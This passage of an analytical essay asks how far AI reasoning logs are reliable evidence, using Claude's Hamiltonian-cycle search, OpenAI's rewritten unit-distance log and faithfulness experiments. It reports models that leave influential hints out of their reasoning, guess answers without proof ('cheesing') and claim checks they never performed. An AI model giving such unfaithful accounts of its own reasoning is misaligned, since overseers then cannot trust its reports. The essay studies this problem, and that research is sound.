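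Knuth's account leaves it unclear which solution Claude went back to in the most important step of the search. He says the annealing in exploration 20 was on the grid for m = 4, which has four layers, numbered 0 to 3. But when he describes how Claude went back to that solution, he mentions only layers 0, 1 and 2. He may have left out layer 3 because it used the same choice of moves at every point, or Claude may have gone back to a solution for m = 3, which has exactly three layers. Checking plan.md would probably settle the question.

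The file also had gaps. Claude sometimes stopped on random errors, and when Stappers restarted it, some of the earlier search results were lost. After every two or three test programs, he had to remind it "again and again" to document its progress, even though his instructions required this without exception. If Claude wrote up several runs together after a reminder, it already had the results of the later runs when it described the earlier ones. Knuth doesn't say whether this happened.

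We know about these problems only because Stappers mentioned them to Knuth, since a file doesn't normally note which entries are missing from it. They matter for judging how independently Claude worked. A blog post, *Notes on Knuth's Hamiltonian Cycles Paper*, concludes from them that the 31 explorations were "not autonomous research" and that Claude is a fast, creative collaborator that needs hand-holding. Someone who had read only Claude's own notes might have formed a more favorable view of Claude. To judge how much Stappers contributed, readers would also need his prompts.

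The notes also contained mistakes. In exploration 4, Claude wrote the wrong formula for its three-dimensional serpentine. Knuth recognized the serpentine as a classical sequence from one of his own books and supplied the right formula. A reader who didn't know the sequence might have copied the wrong formula.

### The even case and a paper on two agents

Claude's program works only when m is odd. Stappers asked it to continue with even values, but it eventually got stuck and could no longer write and run its exploration programs correctly, so he stopped the search. He tried again a few days later, for about four hours. Claude spent the last part of that session mostly on speeding up its search, although it needed a construction. Stappers suggested Google's CP-SAT solver, and Claude could then find solutions within seconds, but this still didn't lead to a general rule. Watching the work presumably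 helped him make that suggestion.

Knuth's friend Ho Boon Suan then used GPT-5.3-Codex to produce a program for even m ≥ 8, and GPT-5.4 Pro later wrote a 14-page proof that the program is correct. Knuth links to a record of the conversation that produced the proof, but it presumably leaves out the raw chain of thought, which OpenAI doesn't show users.

Maximilian Reitbauer found a simpler rule for odd m, which depends only on s and j. The write-up, *An Alternative Hamiltonian Decomposition of the Three-Dimensional Torus Digraph*, presents it as a finished result, in the style Medawar complained about. Knuth mentions in one sentence that Reitbauer got his proof by pasting text back and forth between GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but he doesn't say what each model contributed.

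Keston Aquino-Michaels addressed that kind of question. He also worked with GPT and Claude, as two agents that shared data. They produced another solution for odd m and a solution for even m that was much simpler than the one from GPT-5.3-Codex. His 20-page paper, "Completing Claude's cycles", analyses how the agents worked together. Knuth thought this analysis was the best part of the work because it might help people tackle other problems.

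The paper is in a public repository, where Knuth writes that Aquino-Michaels recorded his studies "faithfully". Park, who was independently working on the same problem, describes the contents as constructions for odd and even m "together with computational exploration". Park's later paper, *Hamilton decompositions of equal-side directed tori* (2026), also cites an archived version. Neither Knuth nor Park mentions whether the records include the complete messages between the agents. If they do, this is a better case than Knuth's, because readers can check the analysis against the original text. Otherwise, readers again have one person's account of logs they can't see.

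Solutions were sometimes found without a proof. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a much simpler construction for even m that came from a multi-agent search, probably Aquino-Michaels's. The search checked the construction by computer up to m = 2000 but did not prove it in general. A later note reported full-length proof drafts written by AI. Meanwhile, Park had used a different construction to prove that solutions exist for every m from 3 upwards, and had formalized the proof in Lean. Readers who only want to know whether the tours exist can rely on Park's proof and don't need the logs.

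### Fourteen mathematicians read o3-mini-high's reasoning

Knuth's account follows one search that succeeded on odd m. *Beyond benchmark scores* (Ho, Denain and Glazer, 2025) covers many more attempts, including failures. For the study, 14 mathematicians analysed 29 logs containing the raw chain of thought from o3-mini-high, OpenAI's o3-mini model on its high-effort setting. Ho, Denain and Glazer work with Epoch AI, a research organization that evaluates AI models. The problems came from FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of very difficult mathematics questions whose answers a computer can check.

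The model answered 13 of the 29 problems correctly. People outside OpenAI could normally learn only that score, but here the company shared the raw, unsummarized reasoning text. The mathematicians rated the model from 1 to 5 on measures including how well it drew on relevant mathematical results, whether it solved each problem in the intended way, and how closely its reasoning resembled a human mathematician's.

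Some of the correct answers were partly guesses. In one log, the model reached a correct conjecture through informal reasoning. A mathematician would then have tried to prove it, but the model assumed it was true and used it to get the answer. Ho and colleagues call this "cheesing" and found it in a substantial minority of the correct solutions. An automatic grader can't distinguish these solutions from the other correct ones because it checks only the final answer.

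A score also doesn't show how close the wrong answers were. About 18% of the incorrect solutions were very close to being right. One of them, on a problem about partitions (ways of writing a number as a sum), received no credit on the benchmark even though it needed just one more summation. The problem's author was "so impressed" by how far the model had got.

The reviewers also found hallucinations in about three-quarters of the logs. The model often got terms and formulas wrong, wrote "(…)" in place of missing details, and tried to fetch information from web addresses that didn't exist. Since only 16 of the 29 answers were wrong, several correct answers must have come from logs with hallucinations.

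On about two-thirds of the logs, the mathematicians rated the model at least 3 out of 5 for finding relevant results. They thought it was extremely knowledgeable, but most thought it lacked creativity. One wrote that it had a small number of favourite ideas and made no real progress once it had tried them all. Nobody could have noticed this pattern from a log that left out the failed attempts.

Some of the raw text was not worth reading. Sometimes the model finished a problem and then repeated its final answer over and over, occasionally redoing some arithmetic. An editor could cut most of this repetition with little loss, although it did show the reviewers how oddly the model behaves.

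OpenAI ran this study's evaluation and supplied only some of the logs, and Ho and colleagues don't explain how OpenAI chose them. There were so few logs that choosing a few different ones could have changed the percentages a lot. The study also didn't prioritize faithfulness. When a reviewer writes that the model didn't attempt a proof, the evidence is that no proof appears in the log. By Duncker's rule, a log is weakest as evidence about what it leaves out, so the model may have had better grounds for its conjecture than the reviewer could see.

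o3-mini is an old model, released in early 2025, so the reviewers' opinions about its creativity and its poor memory for formulas are weak evidence about current models. Their finding that a right answer can rest on an unproved guess is more likely to matter for later models, because any model can guess this way on a benchmark that checks only answers.

### The missing comparison

Knuth found a proof and counted 760 solutions from Claude's final program, but he already knew the story of the search, so we can't say whether the story helped him. Nobody gave the program alone to a second group of mathematicians, who might have found the same proof and count. Some readers might also do better without the story, if the near miss in exploration 27 tempted them to keep trying to fix it.

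Epoch's study has the same problem. Its reviewers could see guesses and hallucinations that a score doesn't show, but Ho and colleagues didn't have a comparison group read a reasoning summary or a solution the model wrote up afterwards. A good summary might have shown most of the cheesing in far fewer words. The reviewers' conclusions are also hard to check, because there was no independent record of how the model reached its answers.

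Case reports also tend to come from successful searches. If Claude had made no progress on odd m, Knuth would probably not have written about it, and a log of 31 failed explorations might have looked like a waste of time.

*The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) comes closer to the right design, though its readers were AI agents. One agent received an ordinary research paper, and another received a package that also recorded what had failed. Both took about three hours to carry out the published method, and they scored 0.250 and 0.246. They behaved differently only when they looked for improvements. The agent with the record of failures had notes that ruled out a class of strategies, and it kept its search near the published method. The comparison used only one agent on each side, and an agent can read a long log much faster than a mathematician can.

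## What readers could learn from the edited logs OpenAI published

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry, and published a 125-page account of the model's reasoning. The account contains many failed attempts, far more than Knuth described in his paper on Claude. But it is a rewritten version of the raw log, and readers don't have the original to compare it with.

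### The unit distance problem

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly distance 1 apart if you place n points on a flat sheet. Points spaced 1 apart in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n. Erdős did better by shrinking the grid. The number 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a point well inside a large grid has 16 others at a distance of √65. If you shrink the grid by a factor of √65, these distances become 1, and there are about 8n pairs. Larger numbers with more such sums give about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, for a fixed c. Since c/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, this count grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, and most experts agreed.

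OpenAI's model proved that, for infinitely many n, some arrangement has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The proof gave no value for δ. Soon afterwards, Sawin showed in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) that δ = 0.014 works.

The construction extends Erdős's idea. The points of his grid are the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are integers. In this number system, the prime 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i), and 13 factors as (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying 2 + i by 3 + 2i gives 4 + 7i, while multiplying it by 3 − 2i gives 8 − i. These products correspond to the two ways of writing 65 as a sum of two squares, 4² + 7² and 8² + 1². Each further prime that splits this way doubles the number of choices, and so doubles the number of directions in which a point has neighbours at the right distance.

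The model replaced the Gaussian integers with larger number systems called number fields, and let their size grow. In the fields it used, a single prime can supply f pairs of factors instead of one, where f measures the size of the field, so t primes supply tf pairs and 2^(tf) choices. Not every choice yields a usable direction, but this reduces the count by at most a factor of H^f, where H depends on the field the construction starts from. That leaves at least (2^t/H)^f directions, which grows exponentially with f if 2^t is larger than H. The number of points, n, is also at most exponential in f, so each point has, on average, at least a fixed power of n neighbours at distance 1.

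The hard part is finding an infinite sequence of such fields, called a tower, in which the same t primes keep splitting and H stays fixed. The model did this using a theorem that Golod and Shafarevich published in 1964. Number theorists knew these methods well, but few people had seriously looked for a counterexample to Erdős's conjecture.

### What OpenAI released

OpenAI's announcement (2026) links to a proof, a companion paper by outside mathematicians, and what OpenAI calls an abridged version of the chain of thought.

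The proof paper, OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances*, is mostly an exposition that people edited and expanded with references and explanations. It also prints the prompt and the model's final answer, which it describes as verbatim. The answer is about three pages long and contains no failed attempts. Its formulas have stray commas and missing brackets that an editor would normally have fixed, which supports the claim that it is verbatim. Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* reports that OpenAI didn't release the model's original output, which is true of the chain of thought but not of the answer.

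The companion paper, *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, gives a shorter proof and includes comments on the result from each of its nine authors. The "AI proof" it refers to throughout is a cleaned-up version. According to a footnote, the model produced the original in one shot, and people then improved the exposition with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

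The log is OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem*. Its one-sentence abstract describes it as a "rewritten summary" of the chain of thought. The abstract doesn't specify whether a person or a model did the rewriting, what OpenAI cut or how long the original was, so the 125 pages could be most of the original or a small fraction of it.

These documents are still better evidence of how independently the model worked than Knuth's paper was for Claude, because they include the full prompt. An AI wrote that prompt and asked for either a proof or a disproof of Erdős's conjecture, without hinting at which was right. According to *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances*, an automatic grader judged the answer probably correct before any person studied it. But OpenAI had tested the model on a collection of Erdős's problems, and the announcement doesn't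 link to its reasoning on the others. As Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine mathematicians, points out, a published success doesn't show how often AI has wrongly claimed a proof.

### False paths in the rewritten log

The rewritten log is much easier to read than most raw logs. It's written in full sentences in the first person, and it usually includes the reason an idea fails. In one early attempt, the model takes several arrows of length 1, pointing in arbitrary directions, and marks every point it can reach by adding some of them. Three arrows give 8 points, like a drawing of a cube, with 12 pairs of points at distance 1. With d arrows, there are n = 2^d points and about ½ n log₂ n such pairs. That is fewer than Erdős's grid gives when n is large, because each new direction doubles the number of points.

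This failure is instructive because the model then looks for a way to get many directions without so many points, which the number fields eventually provide. Other attempts are less instructive. One uses powers of the number (3 + 4i)/5, which all have length 1, but the directions they give turn out to belong to Erdős's grid again. Another uses finite fields, which are number systems with finitely many elements. They allow many more unit distances, but the model can't turn those arrangements into points in the ordinary plane.

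The model also looks for ways to prove the conjecture. It tries a result by Guth and Katz about how often distances repeat, but this gives an upper limit of about n^(3/2) pairs, which is worse than the limit of n^(4/3) known since 1984. It also considers methods from graph theory, Fourier analysis and the study of rigid frameworks, but they all fall well short of what a proof requires.

Some ideas recur, such as the arrows on pages 2, 9 and 10 and finite fields on pages 5, 12 and 59. The passages on finite fields conflict. Page 5 puts the number of unit distances at around n^(4/3) for suitable n, while page 59 puts it at around n^(3/2). An editor who wanted a neat story would have merged these passages and removed the conflict, so OpenAI's rewriting probably kept much of the original's untidiness. But a reader still can't tell how many times the model returned to finite fields.

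Readers also can't easily tell whose judgements the log contains. On page 60, after a comparison of two quantities, it reads "This is the decisive inequality." The comparison did turn out to be decisive, but the model was still checking the argument and changing parts of it over the remaining 65 pages. The model may have been confident and right, or whoever rewrote the log may have known the ending and made the sentence firmer. Medawar complained that scientific papers hide this kind of hindsight, and a rewritten log can hide it too, while looking like a record made at the time.

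### Failures that help explain the proof

Some of the failed attempts make the final proof easier to understand. The proof needs two sets of primes: ℓ primes that define the starting field, which I'll call building primes, and t primes that supply the directions, which I'll call splitting primes.

 The model's final answer chooses the building primes first and the splitting primes afterwards, and it doesn't explain why.

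On page 56 of the log, the model works out what happens if the splitting primes are chosen first. Every building prime then has to satisfy a separate condition for each splitting prime, and only enormous primes do. This makes the loss factor H far too large, because its logarithm grows like t^(3/2) log t, while the gain from the splitting primes is only t log 2. If the building primes are chosen first, they can be small. The splitting primes may then be enormous, but their size only makes δ smaller and can't make it zero. With ℓ building primes, the model can use a number of splitting primes proportional to ℓ², while the logarithm of H grows only like ℓ log ℓ, so the gain exceeds the loss once ℓ is large enough.

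Like the hollow cube in Lakatos's classroom, this failed attempt shows why a step that looks arbitrary is there. Readers can check the calculation, so the attempt would show this even if the rewriting had distorted the history. The order in which the model had its ideas is less clear. After noting on page 57 that it may have chosen the primes in the wrong order, the model returns to the difficulties the wrong order causes, and on page 60 it presents the right one as if it were new. Either the model lost track of its idea or the rewriting disturbed the sequence. Someone learning the proof hardly needs to know which happened, but it matters a lot to someone judging the model.

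The log also helps explain why people had missed the construction. Will Sawin, who also co-wrote the companion paper, points out that the natural way to generalize Erdős's grid is to pick one larger number field and use more and more primes. Whichever field you pick, you get Erdős's bound again, so nothing suggests that the choice of field matters. Jacob Tsimerman, another co-author, had briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of limited size. He had thought of letting the size grow but found this "very scary" because such arguments are hard to control and often fail.

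On page 8, the model reaches the obstacle Sawin describes and writes that the size of the field "has not helped yet". It then considers what would happen if one small prime kept splitting in larger and larger fields. A rough estimate gives almost n² unit distances, which is impossible, so it concludes that it has overlooked a drawback. On page 9, it considers a tower of fields that might limit this drawback, writes that it knows no ready-made theorem for this, and moves on to other ideas. The main ingredients of the proof therefore appear very early, in a calculation with an impossible result.

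Another abandoned idea resembles a later improvement. On page 58, the model considers using higher powers of the splitting primes, which would give more than two choices for each pair of factors, but drops the idea because other losses might cancel the gain. Sawin later simplified the proof in much this way, using a high power of a single splitting prime. Alon and colleagues give a worked example in which that prime is 101 and the building primes are just 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17. They call the model's argument "unnecessarily subtle" by comparison.

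Cutting everything the final proof doesn't use would have removed the passage on higher powers, and with it a good lead for readers looking for improvements. But Sawin doesn't seem to have needed that passage, and a correct proof was apparently enough for experts at his level to work from. According to Alon and colleagues, he had the idea after reading the model's proof, and they don't connect it with the log. In their account of the mathematics, the log appears only in one quotation and one footnote.

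### What the mathematicians concluded about the model

The companion paper uses the log mainly to judge the model. It doesn't say whether its assessment is based on the raw chain of thought or the rewritten one. Its longest quotation, about number fields deserving "a closer look", matches the published text apart from omissions, so it came either from the rewritten version or from raw text that the rewriting kept. If the assessment is based on the raw version, its conclusions may be better founded than they look, but other readers can't check them.

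Arul Shankar noticed that a significant majority of the model's thoughts were attempts to build a counterexample, although most experts believed that none existed. He took this as a sign of some combination of good intuition, willingness to try long shots and a predisposition to attempt constructions. This conclusion depends heavily on what OpenAI cut. Suppose the model had spent 200 pages looking for a counterexample and 200 trying to prove the conjecture. An editor who wanted to show how the model reached its answer might keep 100 of the pages on counterexamples and only 20 of the pages on proofs. The model would then seem to have favoured counterexamples.

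The prompt may also have had an effect. It excludes partial progress, and specifically a small improvement on the known limit of n^(4/3). Proving the conjecture would have required lowering that limit almost to n, while a single family of counterexamples would be enough to disprove it. A model with no particular bias toward constructions might reasonably have put most of its effort into looking for counterexamples.

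Shankar also writes that the model went through ideas quickly until it reached the crucial one, and then homed in on the proof "quite methodically". A summary of almost any successful search would give that impression, because shortening each failed idea makes the model seem quick to move on, and removing wrong turns near the end makes it seem methodical. His observation that the model tried ideas from a wide range of mathematics is much more reliable, since cutting can only reduce the number of ideas in a log.

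Victor Wang used the log to ask where the model's ideas came from. He wondered whether Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna, who had written about towers of number fields, expected an AI company to benefit from their work, and he thought the log probably indicated that the model had used it. Page 58 of the published log mentions "Hajir-Maire type results". The model's final answer doesn't name Hajir or Maire and refers only to a standard form of the Golod–Shafarevich argument. Readers who want to assess Wood's complaint that the model's paper didn't properly credit closely related work can therefore find relevant information in the log that isn't in the answer.

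Wang's inference would hold if the editor had only shortened the failures, since cutting can't add a name to a log. But the proof paper credits Hajir and Maire's method, and whoever rewrote the log might have known this and replaced a vague description with their names. The model also mentions these results to question whether they will be good enough, so the passage is less of an acknowledgement than it first appears.

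In other places, the rewriting may have hidden where a statement came from. On page 12, the model considers a statement about "unimodular" numbers that would contradict a known theorem. It concludes that the word must mean something different in number theory and that this resolves the contradiction. The model may have half remembered the statement from a paper or made it up as a test. The edited passage doesn't show which, but the original might.

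The model built its tower from extensions whose size is a power of 3, although powers of 2 make the notation a little simpler. Pages 119 and 120 of the published log cover this choice at some length, and the model's final answer also includes a reason in brackets. In a footnote to the companion paper, however, Alon and colleagues call the reason unclear and mention a single line of the log about "nuisances" that disappear with 3. The fields in the tower have to be totally real, meaning they contain only real numbers however one represents them inside the complex numbers. Complex conjugation is a symmetry that undoes itself when applied twice, and a group whose size is a power of 3 has no such symmetry except the one that changes nothing. The fields therefore stay totally real automatically with powers of 3, while the model would have had to ensure this separately with powers of 2.

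The mathematicians may have had a different version of the text, or they may have missed the passage near the end of a very long document. If they missed it, then even expert readers can overlook a full explanation in a log. The reason the passage gives is sound, and anyone can check it. It would still be sound if an editor had removed the model's first attempt with powers of 2, but readers would not have known that the model changed its mind.

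Timothy Gowers asked whether the model searches as efficiently as a mathematician. He suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest set of hints that would let experts reconstruct it, allowing for the time they would need. For the unit distance problem, his hints are to look for a counterexample and to generalize the best known construction. Sawin added another, which is to try number fields of increasing size while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers thinks this list is fairly short, and probably much shorter than the one for Guth and Katz's proof about distinct distances.

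A reader can find roughly where the model arrived at each of these ideas. It considers a counterexample on page 2, turns to number fields on page 6 and tries a fixed prime in growing fields on page 8. But page numbers in a rewritten log are a poor measure of effort, because the model might have reached the idea on page 8 almost at once or after thousands of discarded lines. Gowers saw no obvious signs in the chain of thought that the model searches less efficiently than people do, but if he was reading the shortened version, OpenAI could have cut many of those signs.

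After checking the proof, OpenAI ran its models on the problem with varying amounts of computation and published how often they succeeded. These success rates are more useful for this question than a log of one successful run because they also count the failed runs.

Gowers also cautioned that a lot of "actual thought" might be going on behind each step that the model presents as its chain of thought. If so, the search could be far less efficient than it looks, and publishing the raw log wouldn't show whether he is right, because the raw log also omits thinking that never became text.

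## Experiments on whether the log reflects how the answer was reached

Reading a log more closely can't settle whether a lot of thought goes on behind each written step, as Gowers suggested it may. Someone who runs the model can learn more by changing the question or the log and checking whether the answer changes. Researchers mostly plant a hint in the question, stop the log early, or delete or change one of its steps.

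### Planting a hint

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the treasurer's remark about typing up the 19th late at night affects where her agent looks. She runs the agent 100 times with the remark and 100 times without it. The agent goes straight to the 19th in 90 of the runs with the remark and 20 of the runs without it, so about 70 of the 90 went there because of the remark. If the remark appears in only 10 of those 90 logs, roughly 60 or more logs leave out the reason the agent went straight to the 19th.

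She needs the runs without the remark because a model's behaviour varies from run to run. An agent that goes to the 19th might have gone there without the remark, in which case its log can leave the remark out without missing anything important.

A log that omits an influential hint is clear evidence of unfaithfulness, because the researcher planted that influence. Mentioning the hint is weaker evidence of faithfulness, since the log may still omit influences that nobody planted. Hints also give the model an answer it would normally have to work out in the log, so a model that doesn't mention hints might still write out its calculations accurately when it has to do them.

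Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) is a well-known study of this kind, and its title gives its conclusion. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) cites it as one reason not to assume that a model's written reasoning matches its internal reasoning.

### A missing fact in a logic program

*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) removes information needed for a proof, whereas other experiments add a hint. In the programming language Prolog, a program consists of facts and if-then rules. A rule might say that Alice may open the payroll system if she has security training and approval. Another rule makes her approval depend on a background check, which in turn depends on the fact that someone confirmed her identity. If you remove that fact, the program can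 no longer prove that Alice may open the system.

The researchers generated programs like this with meaningless names, and paired each provable query with one they had made unprovable by altering a single fact. The hardest programs needed a chain of 22 steps and were about 62,000 tokens long. A model that answers "unprovable" for the right reason should be able to name the missing fact.

GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 of the 100 unprovable queries at this depth, but its reasoning cited the missing fact in only 34 of those cases. In 21 it cited something else as unprovable that the program could prove. In another 15 its explanation was vague or incomplete, and in the remaining 14 it gave only the answer.

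However, OpenAI keeps GPT-5.5's full reasoning private, so the researchers had to use the reasoning summaries. In some of the 29 vague or empty cases, the model may have found the missing fact and the summary left it out. If that happened in all 29, the true figure would be 63 out of 84, or 75%, rather than the published 40%. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell where in that range it lies. The 21 wrong explanations are harder to blame on the summaries, because shortening a text shouldn't add a false claim, although a model that writes summaries can make mistakes.

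The same difficulty affects any faithfulness test on a model with hidden reasoning. In the treasurer's case, a summary that doesn't mention her late-night remark might come from a log that omitted it or one that discussed it at length.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose raw reasoning is available, did worse. The missing fact appeared in only 11% of the logs for its 91 correct rejections, so poor summaries can't fully explain low scores on this test. But DeepSeek's logs may still have been faithful. By this point the model was rejecting almost every query, including 97 of the 100 provable ones, each time on the grounds that some condition lacked support when the program did support it. Al-Negheimish and colleagues call such reasoning unfaithful to "the actual derivation of a query", by which they mean the correct derivation. If DeepSeek lost track of a long program and wrongly concluded that some fact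 was missing, a log with that fact as the reason would fail their test even though it accurately recorded what determined the answer.

This makes the study better evidence about whether a model was right by luck than about whether its log reflects how it reached the answer. Scoring the answers alone would credit DeepSeek with 91 correct rejections, but most of them rested on a mistake that can be found only by reading the logs. The researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.5 to read the logs and checked a tenth of the problems by hand.

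### Stopping the log early

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, cut a model's log off after each sentence and made the model answer at once. They did this by adding the marker that ends the model's thinking and then the opening characters of an answer, such as the start of a box for a number. This gives answers A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, where Aᵢ is the answer after the first i sentences and A₀ is the answer before any reasoning. The last switch is at the largest i for which Aᵢ and Aᵢ₊₁ differ, and any text after it left the answer unchanged.

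For Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, the answer changed at some point in only 32% of queries, on average across four kinds of task. The model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change.

The average combines very different results across tasks. When Qwen3-4B had to pick one tool from a list, its answer stayed the same throughout its reasoning in 97.7% of cases. The figure was 58.6% for multiple-choice questions and 53.5% for writing a search query, but only 19.4% for mathematical questions with a numerical answer. Datta and colleagues also tried harder benchmarks, where the answer never changed on 27% of problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition for school students, and on 39% of those from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Accuracy on the exam was only 5.2%, so most of those unchanged answers must have been wrong, and further reasoning didn't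 correct them.

If the answer changes as the log goes on, the text before the change probably contributed to it, though the extra computation may have helped the model more than the text's content did. If the answer never changes, the log may explain a decision the model had already made, as the paper's title suggests.

But it may also be a check, like adding up a restaurant bill a second time. Someone who gets the same total both times hasn't made up the second calculation to justify the first, because she would have changed her answer if the totals had differed. Early stopping can't distinguish a check that confirmed the answer from an argument that could never have changed it, so the 760 tokens might include plenty of both.

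The amount of text after the last switch also depends on whether brief changes count as switches. In multiple-choice and numerical questions, the answer often changed for up to three sentences and then changed back. Datta and colleagues regard these flips as noise, so they also report results that count a new answer only once it has lasted several sentences. On the AIME problems, this raises the share of the log after the last switch from 16% to 33%.

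A forced answer can also misidentify when a model made a decision. Bogdan and colleagues give the example of a model working out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The right answer is 19, because each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, but the first 6 (0110) loses its leading zero. The model starts with 20, the result of 5 × 4, but in sentence 13 it begins converting the number to decimal, which eventually leads it to 19.

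When Bogdan and colleagues let the model continue freely from each point in the log, sentence 13 greatly increased its chance of getting the right answer. When they forced an immediate answer instead (early stopping), the sentence seemed to make no difference, because the model had not yet done the calculation that the sentence introduces. Early stopping would make the later sentence that contains the result look like the important one.

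### Deleting or changing a step

Bogdan and colleagues tested which sentences matter by restarting the model just before each sentence and letting it write a different one. They used a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the output of DeepSeek R1, and chose ten math problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect log for each problem. The 20 logs averaged 144 sentences, and the researchers generated about 100 new continuations for each sentence.

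Some continuations began with much the same sentence in other words, so the researchers kept only those that began with a different idea. They then compared the final answers. If p(a) is the probability of answer a when the original sentence stays, and q(a) is its probability when another sentence takes its place, the importance of the sentence is

D(q‖p) = Σ q(a) log [q(a)/p(a)],

summed over all the answers. This is zero if the replacement makes no difference. Suppose the model answers 19 in 90% of runs with the original sentence and 20 in the rest, but without it the shares are 30% and 70%. Then the importance is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.1), or about 1.03.

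A high score shows that the sentence influenced the answer, though not necessarily for the reason it states. A low score is harder to interpret, because the model may not have used the sentence, or it may have had another way to reach the same result. If the treasurer's agent had reread both figures after the line "320, bank 230" was deleted, the deletion would have had no effect, even though comparing the figures solved the problem.

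On average, the most important sentences were those where the model made a plan, expressed doubt or went back on something it had written. Calculations made up a third of the text, the largest share of any type, but they mattered less by this measure because an earlier plan had usually determined them. These results come mainly from one fairly small model and 20 logs. If they hold more widely, tidying a log could remove some of its most important sentences, because an editor would probably cut doubts, such as "Wait, no" in the treasurer's raw log, before calculations.

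### Answers that don't follow from the log

A researcher can check, without intervening, whether the answer follows from the text above it. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, did this with a task simple enough to make the check easy. They gave models a string of identical letters separated by commas and asked how many letters there were. Across 205 models, exact counting broke down abruptly, typically at about 50 letters, and letting a model reason first did not change the median length at which this happened.

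To see why the reasoning didn't help, the researchers classified stored logs from their tests, including all 697 that ended in a wrong answer and 305 that ended in a right answer near or beyond the length at which the model usually failed. In 434 of the 697 wrong cases, or 62%, nobody could derive the model's number from the visible reasoning. Some logs described a method without applying it, some broke off, and some contradicted the answer. Others gave a number before any counting, followed by checks that agreed with it. Throughout one log, a model insisted that it was being careful and reported "multiple checks" of a count of 36 letters, but the log showed no counting, and the correct count was 37.

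The logs didn't always explain correct answers either. Of 80 correct answers beyond a model's usual limit, 30 came with no actual count. One model stopped its tally at 93 and wrote that it would "settle on 198", which was correct. The number apparently came from computation in the network that the log doesn't describe.

The 62% figure for unfaithful logs doesn't apply to reasoning logs in general, because Dai and Fan chose a task on which written notes help little and mostly read logs from the lengths at which models were failing at it. They classified the logs with help from a language model. Some providers supplied paraphrases instead of raw logs, so the problem with GPT-5.5's summaries applies here too.

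In the largest group of failures, 247 of the 697, the log seems to show fairly well what went wrong. The model counted a copy of the string that it was writing out itself, and the copy was the wrong length. In one case it counted to 1,000 before noticing that it had never looked at the real string.

### Tasks that force the work into the text

Someone who wants to rely on logs can reply that hints and multiple-choice questions are too easy to be a fair test, because a model can take the hint or recall the answer without using the log. If a task requires more steps than the network can carry out internally, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them, so at least that part of the log must contribute to the answer.

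Dai and Fan's other experiments support this. Claude Sonnet 5 loses count of identical letters after 89, but it can follow a chain of about 300 instructions of the form "this word points to that word". Because the words differ, the model can write down which one it has reached and find its place again, whereas a note of "40 so far" doesn't show which of the identical letters was the fortieth.

They also gave models a list of swaps between four objects and asked where the objects ended up. Turning reasoning on let 12 of 13 models handle longer lists. The median improvement was 4.6-fold, compared with 1.07-fold for counting.

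Dai and Fan's most direct test used a model called Gemma 4 26B. While the model processed one list of swaps, they replaced part of its internal state with the state from a different list, leaving the original text in place. When the model had to answer immediately, its answers moved towards the other list in 28% to 59% of questions, compared with 13% to 39% after a sham edit. But when it could reason in writing first, it went through the original list again and undid the change in 38 of 39 cases. If the model had already decided on its answer internally and the log only justified it, the change would presumably have survived. This is good evidence that the written steps determined the answer, although it comes from one model on one task.

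In an early-stopping experiment, Datta and colleagues cut almost all of Qwen3-4B's reasoning. Accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and about 60 on numerical ones. Guessing must account for part of that gap, since a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. But the model clearly needed most of its reasoning text to answer many of the numerical questions.

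Even when a model has to write out its arithmetic, it may not have to write down why it chose that arithmetic. An agent that went to the 19th because of the treasurer's remark could compare the two figures in full and still not mention the remark. OpenAI has also found that newer models need fewer written steps for hard problems, so a task that forces one model to write out its steps may not force the next one to. A reader would need new experiments on each model to know which tasks still require written steps.

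### Whether one failure led to the next attempt

A reader of a log that includes failed attempts usually wants to know whether one step led to the next, as well as whether the text as a whole affected the answer. If a log shows that approach A failed and the model then tried B, the model might have tried B anyway, though it's natural to assume that A's failure led to B.

Researchers can test whether one passage in a log led to a later one by replacing the earlier passage and counting how often the later one still appears. Bogdan and colleagues use such a measure for pairs of sentences. They take the probability that the later sentence appears, in some wording, when the earlier one is present, and subtract the probability that it appears when a different sentence replaces the earlier one. In the treasurer's log, the £45 refund seems to have made the agent think of multiples of nine. If the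 agent thought of them in 60% of runs with the refund in the log and 15% without it, the refund helped. If the rate was 60% in both cases, the agent would have thought of them without the false lead, and a reader who learned the trick from the log would have the wrong idea of how the agent found it.

Bogdan and colleagues ran such a test on the problem with the base-16 number. They blocked the model's attention to each sentence in turn and measured how much this changed the probabilities of later words. Blocking sentence 12, where the model decides to recheck its answer of 20, had an especially strong effect on the passage where it notices that 19 and 20 disagree, and on another, about fifty sentences after the recheck, where it explains that the mistake came from counting a leading zero. Knuth's story of Claude's return to an earlier solution includes no such test.

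The wrong answer led the model to recheck its calculation and then find the reason for the error, much as the log implies. Without the first attempt in the log, readers wouldn't know why the model repeated arithmetic that was already correct.

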